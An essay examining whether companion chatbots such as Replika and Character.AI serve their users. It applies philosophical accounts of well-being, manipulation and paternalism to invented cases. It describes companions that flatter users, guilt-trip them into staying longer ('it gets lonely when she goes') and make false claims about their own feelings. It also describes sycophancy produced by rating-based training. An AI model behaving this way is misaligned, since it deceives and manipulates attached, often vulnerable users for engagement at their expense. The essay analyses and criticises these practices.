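# Whether companion chatbots that influence their users can be trusted to serve users' interests

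## What companion chatbots are and what their operators can change

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company offers mainly for a continuing social or emotional relationship with its user. People talk to companions as friends, lovers or confidants. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot and decides its training, instructions, memory, prices and rules. Users' attachment gives the operator unusual influence over how they see themselves, what they believe and how much time they spend with other people. Some of this influence may do users good, as when a companion builds up a timid person's confidence, and some may only keep them talking, but the two can look the same from inside the conversation.

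Under the definition in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a companion chatbot must have companionship as its main design purpose "rather than an incidental feature". This excludes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, even when someone confides in them every night. Users pay less attention to this distinction than designers do. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, a leading companion app, and included 30 long interviews. It found that some people used Replika as a writing assistant and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Research on assistants is therefore relevant to companions too, although assistants aren't designed around attachment.

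### The services and their users

Character.AI and Replika are the best-known companion chatbots. Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in 2025. Replika gives each user their own companion. Eugenia Kuyda launched it in 2017, after the death of her best friend, and described it as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one" in an interview with Rödder for *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. Surfshark, a seller of privacy software, lists PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai, Nomi and Kindroid among the other leading services. *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (Appetizer Mobile, 2025) cites a count by the analytics firm Appfigures of 337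 companion apps earning money in August 2025, 128 of them new that year.

User numbers are rough. The most recent figure for Character.AI comes from state attorneys general, who put it at 12 million users spending an average of two hours a day there, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Character.AI破产资产处置* (2026). Older reports give 20 million a month, but this looks like one old figure that people kept repeating, since Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* gives it for early 2024 and the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) used it again in a January 2026 complaint. The attorneys general also count more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026), but some of these may have been idle for years. Replika's operator claims over 30 million users, while Sacra estimates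 that about 2 million were active in a given month in early 2024.

A much larger number comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which found that 27% of American adults online use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The figure counts people who use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot this way, so it doesn't measure how many have a companion app, but it suggests how far the influence of such a relationship might extend. Among these users, 67% had asked their chatbot about health or lifestyle, 41% about money, and 11% about how to vote, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

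Operators measure a product by engagement, which is how long, how often and how much people use it. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive of Character.AI, said its users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares that with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram.

### What an operator controls

A companion's replies come from a language model, a network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Each time the user writes, the operator's software assembles a text for the model to continue. This text may include hidden instructions, a description of the character, notes about the user and the conversation so far. Fabes and colleagues conclude that a long relationship changes the user herself but changes the companion only in its files. Users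 can write some of those files, but the operator can rewrite all of them.

The model's general temperament comes from training. After training it on huge quantities of text, developers usually tune the model on human ratings. People compare candidate replies, a second model learns their preferences, and developers use that second model to train the first to give replies that would score well. This stage encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which examined five assistants and traced sycophancy to the ratings. Raters preferred a well-written reply that confirmed the user's belief to an accurate one a non-negligible part of the time.

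Those were assistants, and an operator can also tune in the other direction. Manoli and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back for a time after users complained, and began making its successor friendlier. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* quotes the aim as a personality warmer than the current one but less annoying than GPT-4o's. How warm an operator makes a chatbot may affect what a user who hears its praise every evening comes to think of herself.

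Instructions and personas are plain text, so operators can change them more quickly than training. A persona includes details such as name, age, gender and backstory. Without their personas, two companions running on the same model are the same thing, according to Fabes and colleagues, though the persona is often what most convinces a user that she is talking to someone. Replika's users choose a name, an avatar and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. The operator can add lines that the user never sees. One line could have the companion ask after her friends, which could affect her social life. Another could have it raise a new topic whenever she says good night, which could affect her sleep.

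The operator decides what the system stores about a user and when to include it in the model's input, so a compliment or an appeal can draw on something the user confided months ago. Kuyda told Rödder that Replika was testing a version that users could connect to their email, calendar, chats and purchases, and said, as a selling point, that no human being has access to all that. This access would also give the operator an unusually good view of when a user is lonely and whom they have stopped writing to.

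Some companions also appear to write first, sending a good-morning message or asking how an interview went. A separate scheduling system, not the model, starts these exchanges. On a timer or some other trigger, it sends the model a prompt such as "check in on the user". Fabes and colleagues describe the user setting this up, but the operator builds the system and can choose its defaults, and a message that arrives at the same hour every day is a simple way to form a habit.

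Operators also set prices, which matter here less for the income they bring in than for limiting what users can do with their companions. According to Sacra, Replika's subscription unlocks voice calls, roleplay, relationship modes and coping tools. A user who has come to rely on an evening call has to keep paying for it. When Rödder suggested to Kuyda that charging for intimate chat might tie users more closely to the app, she replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?"

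The operator itself can also change. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports. On 2 December, the company named the winning bidder for its platform and models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm that, by Dupré's account, had existed for less than three weeks. If the court approves the sale at hearings on 7 and 8 December, adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the platform, but minors' accounts will not. An adult who confided in a Character.AI chatbot in the summer may find by January that a company she had never heard of holds her chat history.

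### Two cases

Ana, who is invented, is shy and talks to a companion most evenings.

In the bravery case, the companion keeps telling Ana that she is braver than she thinks. It draws on things she has told it, such as the time she sent back a cold meal and the time she spoke up in a meeting. After some weeks, she begins to describe herself differently.

In the sister case, Ana mentions to her companion that she and her sister haven't spoken since the spring. The companion answers that it would be proud of her if she rang her sister. Ana rings, partly because she doesn't want to let the companion down.

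An operator could have caused either of these on purpose, with a line of instructions, or by accident, by training the chatbot on ratings that favoured warmth. Nobody in either case forbids Ana anything or offers her a reward beyond approval. The chatbot influences her through her beliefs about herself in the bravery case, and through her wish to be well thought of in the sister case. In the sister case it also pushes her away from itself and towards a person, as most critics of companions would like. The description leaves open, among other things, whether Ana is brave, whether her sister is kind to her, and whether Ana ever asked for this sort of help.

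### Three accounts of a person's interests

Whether the companion serves Ana's interests depends on what a person's interests are, and philosophers disagree about that. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out the usual three accounts. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, taken as a whole. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and these wants are mostly about the world rather than her own feelings. If Ana wants to be brave, believing that she is brave doesn't give her what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person in themselves, whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

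Suppose the compliment in the bravery case is false and Ana is exactly as timid as she thinks. It cheers her up, she never finds out that it is false, and it causes her no trouble. A hedonist would have no objection. A desire theorist will say the companion has failed Ana if she wants to know what she is really like, however good she feels. An objective-list theorist who counts self-knowledge as a good will object even if Ana would rather have the flattery. But if hearing the compliment often enough makes her braver, it comes true, and these two objections become much weaker.

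Now suppose that Ana rings her sister without wanting to, finds the call tedious and feels no better afterwards, but the two of them are back in touch. The objective-list theorist thinks she has gained something, while the hedonist thinks the call did her no good. The desire theorist thinks it depends on whether Ana, despite her reluctance, wanted to be back in touch more than she wanted to avoid the call. Because wants often conflict like this, many desire theorists look to what a person would want if she were calm and well informed. That is sensible, but it lets somebody else claim to know better than Ana what she wants.

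On these facts, a hedonist would say that the flattery serves Ana's interests and the phone call does not, while an objective-list theorist would say the opposite. An operator that promises to act in its users' interests has therefore not yet promised anything definite. Engagement doesn't help to choose between the accounts either, because we would expect Ana's two hours of use a day both if she were happier and if she wished she could stop.

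### Friendship with a chatbot

A companion chatbot seems to offer friendship, which is one of the goods on the objective list. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota who works on well-being, thinks it offers part of that good, as she explains in a short piece edited by Sventek, *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (2026). For Tiberius, an ideal friendship is an enjoyable, close relationship based on shared activities, between people who care about each other for their own sake. Companion chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they do not care about anyone, at least at this point in their development. But many human friendships also fall short of the ideal, and they are still worth having because they are useful or fun or teach people something about themselves. A companion can be good in the same way, by giving helpful advice or helping some people become better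 at conversation with their human friends.

She worries that companion chatbots could replace human relationships, and she thinks a world where they did would be a dystopia "no matter how fun the chatbots are". Chatbots are so agreeable, she argues, that people may spend too much time with them and too little with disagreeable humans.

Aristotle separated friendships of utility and of pleasure from friendships of virtue, in which each friend cares about the other's well-being and growth. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2025), chatbots can serve some of the functions of the first two. Kuyda answers people who call relationships with chatbots fake by pointing out that we have deep relationships with dogs and cats, which aren't human either. In *Can chatbot friendships make us happy*, the philosopher Michael Meyer also uses the dog as an example, but of a relationship that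 does a person good without being a true friendship. Both can be right, but the comparison makes chatbots look better than they are. A dog may well be fond of its owner, and no company can change its behavior overnight, as it can a chatbot's.

If Tiberius is right about care, "You are braver than you think" is a different kind of statement from "I would be proud of you." The first describes Ana and may be true. But if the companion can't feel pride, its statement about itself is at best a figure of speech, whatever good the phone call does.

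## When influence through an emotional relationship is manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from giving someone reasons and from forcing her. In everyday use the word is a criticism, but most philosophers prefer not to define manipulation as wrong, and some think it is often harmless. They mostly agree on the clear examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) opens with ten, several of which a companion chatbot could use unchanged, such as charming someone into wanting to please or making her feel guilty about what she would rather do. Philosophers disagree about what the examples have in common, so they also disagree about whether some of the things a companion might say to Ana are manipulative.

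In both the bravery case and the sister case, the influence might do Ana good. The goodnight case is less benign. Ana types that she is going to bed, the companion asks whether she is really leaving already and says that it gets lonely when she goes, and she stays for another half hour. Real companions send messages like this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an audit, sorts them into types such as "premature exit" and "emotional neglect".

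### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion offers arguments or incentives, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but both are open, so the other person still makes the decision herself. A manipulator interferes with how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions she can usually rely on. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a cognitive bias or a guilty conscience, and are more effective the more closely they target an individual's weaknesses. Strictly, only the hiding is necessary, and it has to be intentional. (Their shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes exploiting a weakness in the definition.) A nudge, which steers a choice without forbidding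 options or changing incentives much, is manipulative on this account if it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

They give the example of a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends keep showing him the finest martinis until he has one. This isn't manipulation, because he could see what they were doing and take it into account. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, without telling him why. He decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated him, even though the decision is better by his own standards.

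The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, and she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that if someone in Janice's position couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could have resisted, she was moved by a bad reason. But "coerced" is a strong word for what Janice's father does, and most people would call it manipulation. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, whether a salesman's trick counts as manipulation depends on whether the customer is alert enough to spot it. This view also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining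 the salesmen.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's levers, which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. To manipulate her is to try to move a lever away from what the influencer himself sees as its ideal setting. Influence can therefore be manipulative even when it is open and involves no lie. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, but on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks until she gives way. He has used her sympathy to make his preference count for more than he knows it should.

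Because the standard is the influencer's own, sincere people don't count as manipulators. A child who sulks because he thinks his wishes matter most isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is an advertiser who believes in his own emotional appeals, an objection Noggle credits to Gillian Brock. Noggle accepts both results and says we can criticise such people on other grounds. This is awkward when applied to companion chatbots, since an operator whose staff really believed that users were better off talking all night would not be manipulating those users.

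Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could still refuse, and nobody has convinced him that he needs the drug, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The standard counterexample is Iago, who ruins Othello with insinuations, without pressuring him. Most writers on pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate someone.

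Klenk thinks manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. A meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the company sends them because they raise engagement, and would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate, but not if it chose them because they remind users of a reason. Klenk accepts that this makes manipulators of nearly everyone who sells anything, and of parents who get a toddler into a coat by distracting him, because he uses the word neutrally and thinks manipulation is often permissible. So showing that an influence is manipulative in his sense doesn't show that anyone has done wrong.

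### The accounts applied to Ana

The goodnight case is the easiest. The plea pressures Ana by making her feel guilty if she wants to leave. The operator knows the companion won't be lonely when she goes, so on Noggle's account it is encouraging her to feel pity that doesn't fit the facts and to give the companion's supposed wishes more weight than her sleep. The plea also gives her no reason of her own to stay up. Only the hidden-influence account leaves some doubt, because the plea is open but its purpose may not be. The influence is hidden if Ana thinks she is comforting a friend while the operator is lengthening a session, but not if she knows exactly what the company wants and stays anyway. Susser and colleagues describe a very similar tactic at Uber, which used its app to ask drivers who were trying to log out whether they were sure, and to tell them how few dollars they were from an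 arbitrary total.

In the sister case, the companion openly encourages Ana to ring her sister, so nothing is hidden unless the operator has a purpose it hasn't told her about. It might have found, for instance, that users who ring their relatives come back to talk about the call. The pressure is slight, because the companion offers approval and threatens nothing, but Ana rings partly to avoid letting it down, much as the patient takes the drug. Noggle's account counts more strongly against the message, since the operator knows there is nobody to let down. On Klenk's account, the message is a problem because the companion's pride is not a reason for Ana to ring. If she has a reason, it is probably that she misses her sister, which the message doesn't mention.

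Whether the bravery case is manipulation depends almost entirely on the operator. The companion points to the cold meal and the meeting, which are evidence, and Ana loses nothing by disagreeing. But Noggle counts it as deception to assert what you don't believe in order to make someone else believe it, and an operator that has its chatbots tell every shy user the same thing has no belief about Ana. If the operator would have complimented her without any evidence, it was also careless in Klenk's sense. And if it set out to change how she sees her own character and abilities without telling her, it resembles the friends who posted the articles about calories.

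| Is it manipulation? | Bravery case | Sister case | Goodnight case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if Ana doesn't know that the operator set out to change her self-image | No, unless the operator conceals its purpose | Yes, unless Ana sees that the purpose is to keep her there |
| Moving someone away from ideals | Only if the operator doesn't believe the compliment | Yes, if the operator knows that nothing would feel proud | Yes, if the operator knows that nothing would feel lonely |
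| Pressure | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Careless influence | Only if the operator would have paid the compliment without evidence | Probably | Yes |

The sister case is worse than the bravery case by these accounts, even though in it the companion sends Ana towards another person. The problem is mostly the wording. "You told me in March that you miss her" would not be manipulation on any of the four accounts if it were true and the operator had no hidden purpose.

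Some philosophers think no definition will cover all the examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a matter of degree. An influence is closer to the clear cases of manipulation the more it exploits psychological weaknesses, the less transparent it is, and the more it has effects the person doesn't want. By all three measures, the goodnight case is much closer to the clear cases than the bravery case is, at least if Ana likes what is happening to her.

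### Whether "I would be proud of you" deceives

If a person who would feel nothing told Ana "I would be proud of you", it would be a lie. With a companion it is hard to say who is lying, because the operator didn't write the sentence and the model may have no beliefs about its own feelings. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, avoids this problem by defining deception without referring to intention. Under its definition, a chatbot deceives if it misrepresents something material, judged against facts the auditors specify beforehand. Suppose these facts include that the software feels nothing. Then "I would be proud of you" is deceptive, because it misrepresents the software's feelings, and the misrepresentation is material because the promise of pride is part of why Ana picks up the phone.

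But Ana knows that she is talking to software. She might take the sentence as she would a line in a play, and we don't think an actor who makes us cry has wronged us. If she takes it that way, she has no false belief, and it is hard to see how the companion has deceived her.

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for subtle, everyday influences that users have come to find normal. The term also covers the users' own part in deceiving themselves. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* cites an analysis of 582 posts from a Replika forum, which found that users increasingly attended to the companion's apparent needs and moods as if the relationship went both ways. Presumably most of them knew that Replika is an app.

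Knowing this might protect Ana from deception but not from manipulation. On Noggle's account, an emotion only has to be out of place for the influence to be manipulative, and dread of disappointing a piece of software is out of place even in someone who would say that software can't be disappointed. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, who works in online marketing and starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, and she knows why the advertisements are there and tries to ignore them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

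Ana also knows less than she may think. She can learn from a notice that the companion is an AI, but not what instructions the operator gave it or why. On the hidden-influence account, that is the information she needs.

In *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship*, VandenHombergh (2026) argues that making companions that really felt pride wouldn't settle the matter either. It would remove the deception, but befriending one would become exploitative, because users would be taking unjust advantage of vulnerabilities that real friendship requires. He compares this to knowingly taking part in an arranged marriage. His argument concerns what users would owe their companions, however, and doesn't excuse how operators treat users.

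### Human friends do it too

Ana's aunt might also have told Ana that she would be proud of her, and nobody would have complained. Friends flatter each other, sulk, and beg each other to stay for one more drink. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often benign and that courtship may even require a good deal of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities to smooth a conversation as manipulation, and thinks human relations depend on this sort of thing. If they are right, it seems unfair to hold a chatbot to a standard our friends would fail.

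Noggle is stricter about friendship and thinks that giving up manipulation is a precondition for genuine friendship. But even he does not object to the aunt, because she really would be proud, so Ana's wish to please her fits the facts. This answers much of the objection in the sister case. It helps less with the goodnight case, because a friend who says she will be lonely when you go may be telling the truth and still be overemphasizing it.

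One difference is that the aunt has something to lose. If she nags, Ana may stop visiting, and if she hurts Ana, she will probably feel bad about it. BBC Science Focus' *An AI friend will always be on your side* similarly argues that guilt makes it hard for most people to keep up a pretence with someone they are harming, while a machine has no guilt to restrain it or expose it. The people most attached to companion chatbots may also be the easiest to hurt. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites research in which people with low self-esteem or insecure attachment were more prone to form emotional bonds with them. Many human relationships are one-sided too, such as those between doctors and patients or teachers and pupils, and we allow them but hold the stronger party to stricter rules. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, similarly argues that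 AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans.

Scale matters less than people tend to assume, because a remark that is harmless from one friend doesn't become harmful when a million people hear it. But scale does multiply mistakes. An aunt who wrongly advises her nephew to call his sister has misjudged one family, whereas an operator that tells its companion chatbots to encourage contact with relatives will also give that advice to users whose relatives beat them.

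Testing is a more serious difference. A friend learns by trial and error what works on Ana, but an operator can try five goodnight messages on five large groups of users and keep the one after which people stay longest. BBC Science Focus compares this to the way news sites keep rewriting a headline while they watch how thousands of readers respond. This procedure selects messages for their effect, whether or not they give anyone a reason, so it is careless in Klenk's sense. It is less clear how much operators do this. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* calls companion AI an "optimization system embedded in commercial contexts", but treats the risks that follow from commercial incentives as hypotheses to check, not established harms.

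The operator's role can also make a chatbot's influence manipulative. Suppose Ana found out that a friend's employer had been paying him by the hour to spend time with her, and sending him things to say. She would probably feel that the friendship had been a sham, even if everything he said was kind. The objection is that somebody outside the friendship controls one side of it for their own purposes, and it applies to a human friend as well as to a machine. Susser and colleagues make the same point with the pictures on cigarette packets. People assume that a health agency put them there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have paid for them in order to turn smokers into drinkers, the public would rightly feel manipulated, although the pictures were the same.

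Testing and outside control are the best replies to the objection. Both count most strongly against the goodnight case, because the operator gains from every extra minute. They count against the sister case only if the operator gains something from the call.

### Whether a good aim excuses the method

Suppose the operator gains nothing and only wants to get Ana and her sister talking again. Few philosophers think good intentions are enough to make manipulation acceptable, because few think it is wrong only when it does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It seems plausible that Irving did the right thing, and also that an honest way of doing it would have been better. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning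 that its wrongness always counts against it but other things can outweigh it. Noggle allows in a footnote that manipulation may sometimes be the only way to get someone into a better state, and that whether it is permissible depends partly on how much the better state matters.

Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, takes a stricter view. He argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still imposes something on you, because they don't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This explains why what Irving did is still manipulation even though it worked, but it doesn't show that he should have let Tonya go back.

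A good aim, then, excuses a manipulative method only when no honest method would work. Irving may have had no honest alternative. The operator in the sister case has one, because the companion could remind Ana of what she said about her sister. Fewer users might call after an honest reminder than after manipulation, and the operator would then have to argue that the extra calls justify the manipulation. It would also matter whether Ana wants this kind of help at all, which is a question about paternalism.

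### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

An operator may reply that nobody intended the goodnight plea. If people rate warm replies highly, training on their ratings could produce it by accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that AI systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it, and points out that developers often train them to imitate human data. Susser and colleagues and Noggle both hold that manipulation requires intention. Ana loses the same amount of sleep whether or not anyone intended the plea, but on their accounts nobody has manipulated her if it arose by accident.

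Even among humans, manipulation doesn't seem to require a conscious intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call this manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. Marcia Baron thinks someone is manipulative if she aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it.

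The encyclopedia sets out several ways to treat software. We could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and say that software only exerts something like manipulation, or look for a lack of care in the system or its designers. Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. Today's language models can easily list Ana's reasons for ringing her sister, so that limitation matters less than it did, and more depends on what operators train the models to do.

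Judging manipulation by how much care the designers took suits companion chatbots best, because operators measure what their products do. A plea that appears by accident in the first week will show up in the engagement figures as longer sessions, so the operator can excuse it as unintended for a few weeks at most. If the operator finds the cause and keeps the plea, the plea is now deliberate. If it welcomes the longer sessions without asking what caused them, it is reckless in Baron's sense.

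Anyone outside the company would find it harder to show which of these happened because, as *ASSERT* notes, a transcript doesn't reveal intent. A regulator would need either the operator's instructions and test results to prove intent, or a rule that covers effects as well as aims, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does.

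## Paternalism, consent and preferences that change with use

An operator could be completely honest with Ana and still wrong her by deciding what is good for her without asking. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because the paternalist believes it will make her better off or otherwise promote her good.

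If an operator urges Ana to ring her sister because users with family news come back to share it, the operator doesn't meet the last condition. It may be exploiting her, but it isn't being paternalistic. An operator that means well but hides its instructions from her acts without her consent. She hasn't refused the influence, but she can't agree to it without knowing about it. Interference is harder to judge. Dworkin counts lies and threats as clear examples, but he is unsure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. A companion that mentions Ana's sister at a well-chosen moment interferes less than this wife does, if it interferes at all.

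Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure someone knows what she is doing and is choosing freely. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he understood the danger and still wanted to cross.

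Dworkin also distinguishes paternalism about means, which he calls weak, from paternalism about ends, which he calls strong. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, making her wear a seat belt corrects only how she pursues her own goal. If a motorcyclist would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safe, making him wear a helmet overrules what he cares about.

A nudge toward human contact could be any of these. Suppose the companion points out that Ana hasn't mentioned seeing anyone for a week and asks whether that is how she wants it. This is soft paternalism at most if the companion drops the subject when she says yes, but hard paternalism if it keeps bringing the subject up. Urging Ana to ring her sister concerns her means if she has said that she misses her, but her ends if she has said that she is happier without her family. An operator that gives every companion the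 same instruction will therefore correct some users' means and other users' ends, and it won't know which unless it asks them.

Paternalists can blur this distinction by appealing to what someone would want at her best. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe calls paternalism internal when it treats a person's judgement as mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self. Almost any influence could be defended as helping Ana's ideal self, so an operator that wants to influence only her choice of means should go by the goals she has stated.

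### The defence of nudging

The best-known defence of steering people for their own good comes from the lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that leaves them better off. This definition is much broader than that of Dworkin, who remarks that they could have said "benevolence" instead. Sunstein and Thaler argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, as a novice at chess does, and that steering needn't involve coercion, because people can remain free to choose something else.

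Their most important argument is that steering is often unavoidable. In their example, the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put first the food she thinks best for them, arrange the food at random, arrange it to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. The last option may not be possible, though it sounds the most respectful, because if the order of the dishes changes what people take, they may have had no firm preference before she arranged them.

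Suppose Ana mentions to her companion that she and her sister haven't spoken since the spring. The operator could train the companion to give the reply that would do her the most good, or the one that would keep her typing longest. It can't simply train the companion to defer to Ana's own view, because she may not have one until she hears the reply. Even changing the subject would make her less likely to call her sister. This is a good argument against operators who say that they merely give users what they want, but it doesn't show that every way of influencing users is acceptable. For example, the companion doesn't have to tell Ana that it will be hurt if she leaves.

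The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to this kind of method. In a passage quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), they argue that there is something paternalistic, not merely beneficent, about exploiting people's psychological foibles for their own benefit. By that standard, reminding Ana of what she said about her sister is beneficent, while "I would be proud of you" is paternalistic.

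Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, thinks a nudged choice is not fully autonomous, even when the nudge is open and takes people where they want to go. He separates sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. Suppose he keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and the cafeteria's owner has put the bacon below eye level to help people like him. He walks past it. He had the final say and acted on his commitments, but a good explanation of why he didn't take the bacon has to mention the owner. For Enoch, full autonomy means living by your commitments because you chose to. The difference is like that between an archer who hits the target through skill and one who hits it by luck, whom we admire less.

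Because autonomy comes in degrees on this view, an occasional nudge does little harm to it. Enoch also describes someone who raises the subject of holidays only after a good dinner, when his partner is readier to agree, and asks us to imagine a relationship in which almost every exchange is like this. For Ana, talking to a companion every evening is closer to being in that relationship than to eating in a cafeteria. If she would have rung her sister anyway and the companion only reminded her of the date, the call is still mostly her own doing, but it is much less so if she rang only to avoid disappointing the companion.

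Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, worries that repeated nudges may make people less responsible for their own welfare in the long term. He calls this effect infantilisation and admits it is hard to test. If the companion always prompts Ana to ring, she may stop remembering to do it herself. Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, worries instead about chatbots that always give way. Someone who spends years commanding a thing that talks like a person and never objects may get worse at governing herself by reasons. If both are right, a good companion would sometimes disagree with Ana but let her manage her own diary.

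### The case for leading users toward people

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) make a more specific case for the nudge in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They argue that companions should be "bridges, not destinations". They studied what people on five Reddit forums wrote about losing or leaving AI companions, then designed a companion that would lead its users toward human relationships and eventually end.

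The companion looks like a cloud so that users expect from the start that it won't last. If a user is nervous about approaching a new friend at lunch, it offers to rehearse the conversation. The rehearsal is labelled as roleplay and has a button to leave. Afterwards, the companion asks what the user learned and how they might apply it. Other screens list the kind or brave things the user has done with people that month, suggest getting in touch with a friend, and provide a box for writing the message. Once the user has begun doing such things despite their anxiety, the companion suggests ending the companionship.

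There are good reasons to build a companion that pushes its users toward other people. A companion can't care about its user as a friend can, if Tiberius is right, and its operator may change it or shut it down. Most importantly, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users often turned to companions because social anxiety, isolation or a lack of people who would accept them made human contact feel out of reach. A push toward people would help these users get something they already want. One user wrote that a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. They then left it because they didn't want to waste their life hiding in a digital space.

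If an operator has to steer users somehow, steering them toward contact with other people seems much better than steering them toward another hour of chat. But the designers haven't yet tested their screens on users, and experiments are still needed to find out whether companions can increase that contact.

The proposal works less well for users who have no safe people to go to. Some users in the Reddit data said their companion was the only place they could explore their sexuality, gender identity or mental health. Suppose a man's family would throw him out if they knew he was gay. If his companion urged him to open up to his brother, he could lose his home. The operator, which sees only his conversations with the companion, might count the talk with his brother as a success.

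Other users can't get human contact because they are housebound, have moved to a country whose language they don't speak, or have outlived their friends. One of the proposed screens reads "Reach out to a friend you haven't talked to in a while!" A user who has no such friend can't follow this suggestion, and she will see that the designers didn't think of people like her.

Some users don't want more contact with people. A man may have had plenty of friends, found them tiring, and decided he would rather spend his evenings with a chatbot. An objective-list theorist can say he is missing something good, and may be right. But if he understands what he is giving up, an operator that keeps pushing him toward people is practising hard paternalism about his ends, the kind that most needs justifying. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that designs must avoid paternalism,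 that some users may have no human relationships to move on to, and that it is an open question whether their approach respects people who prefer AI.

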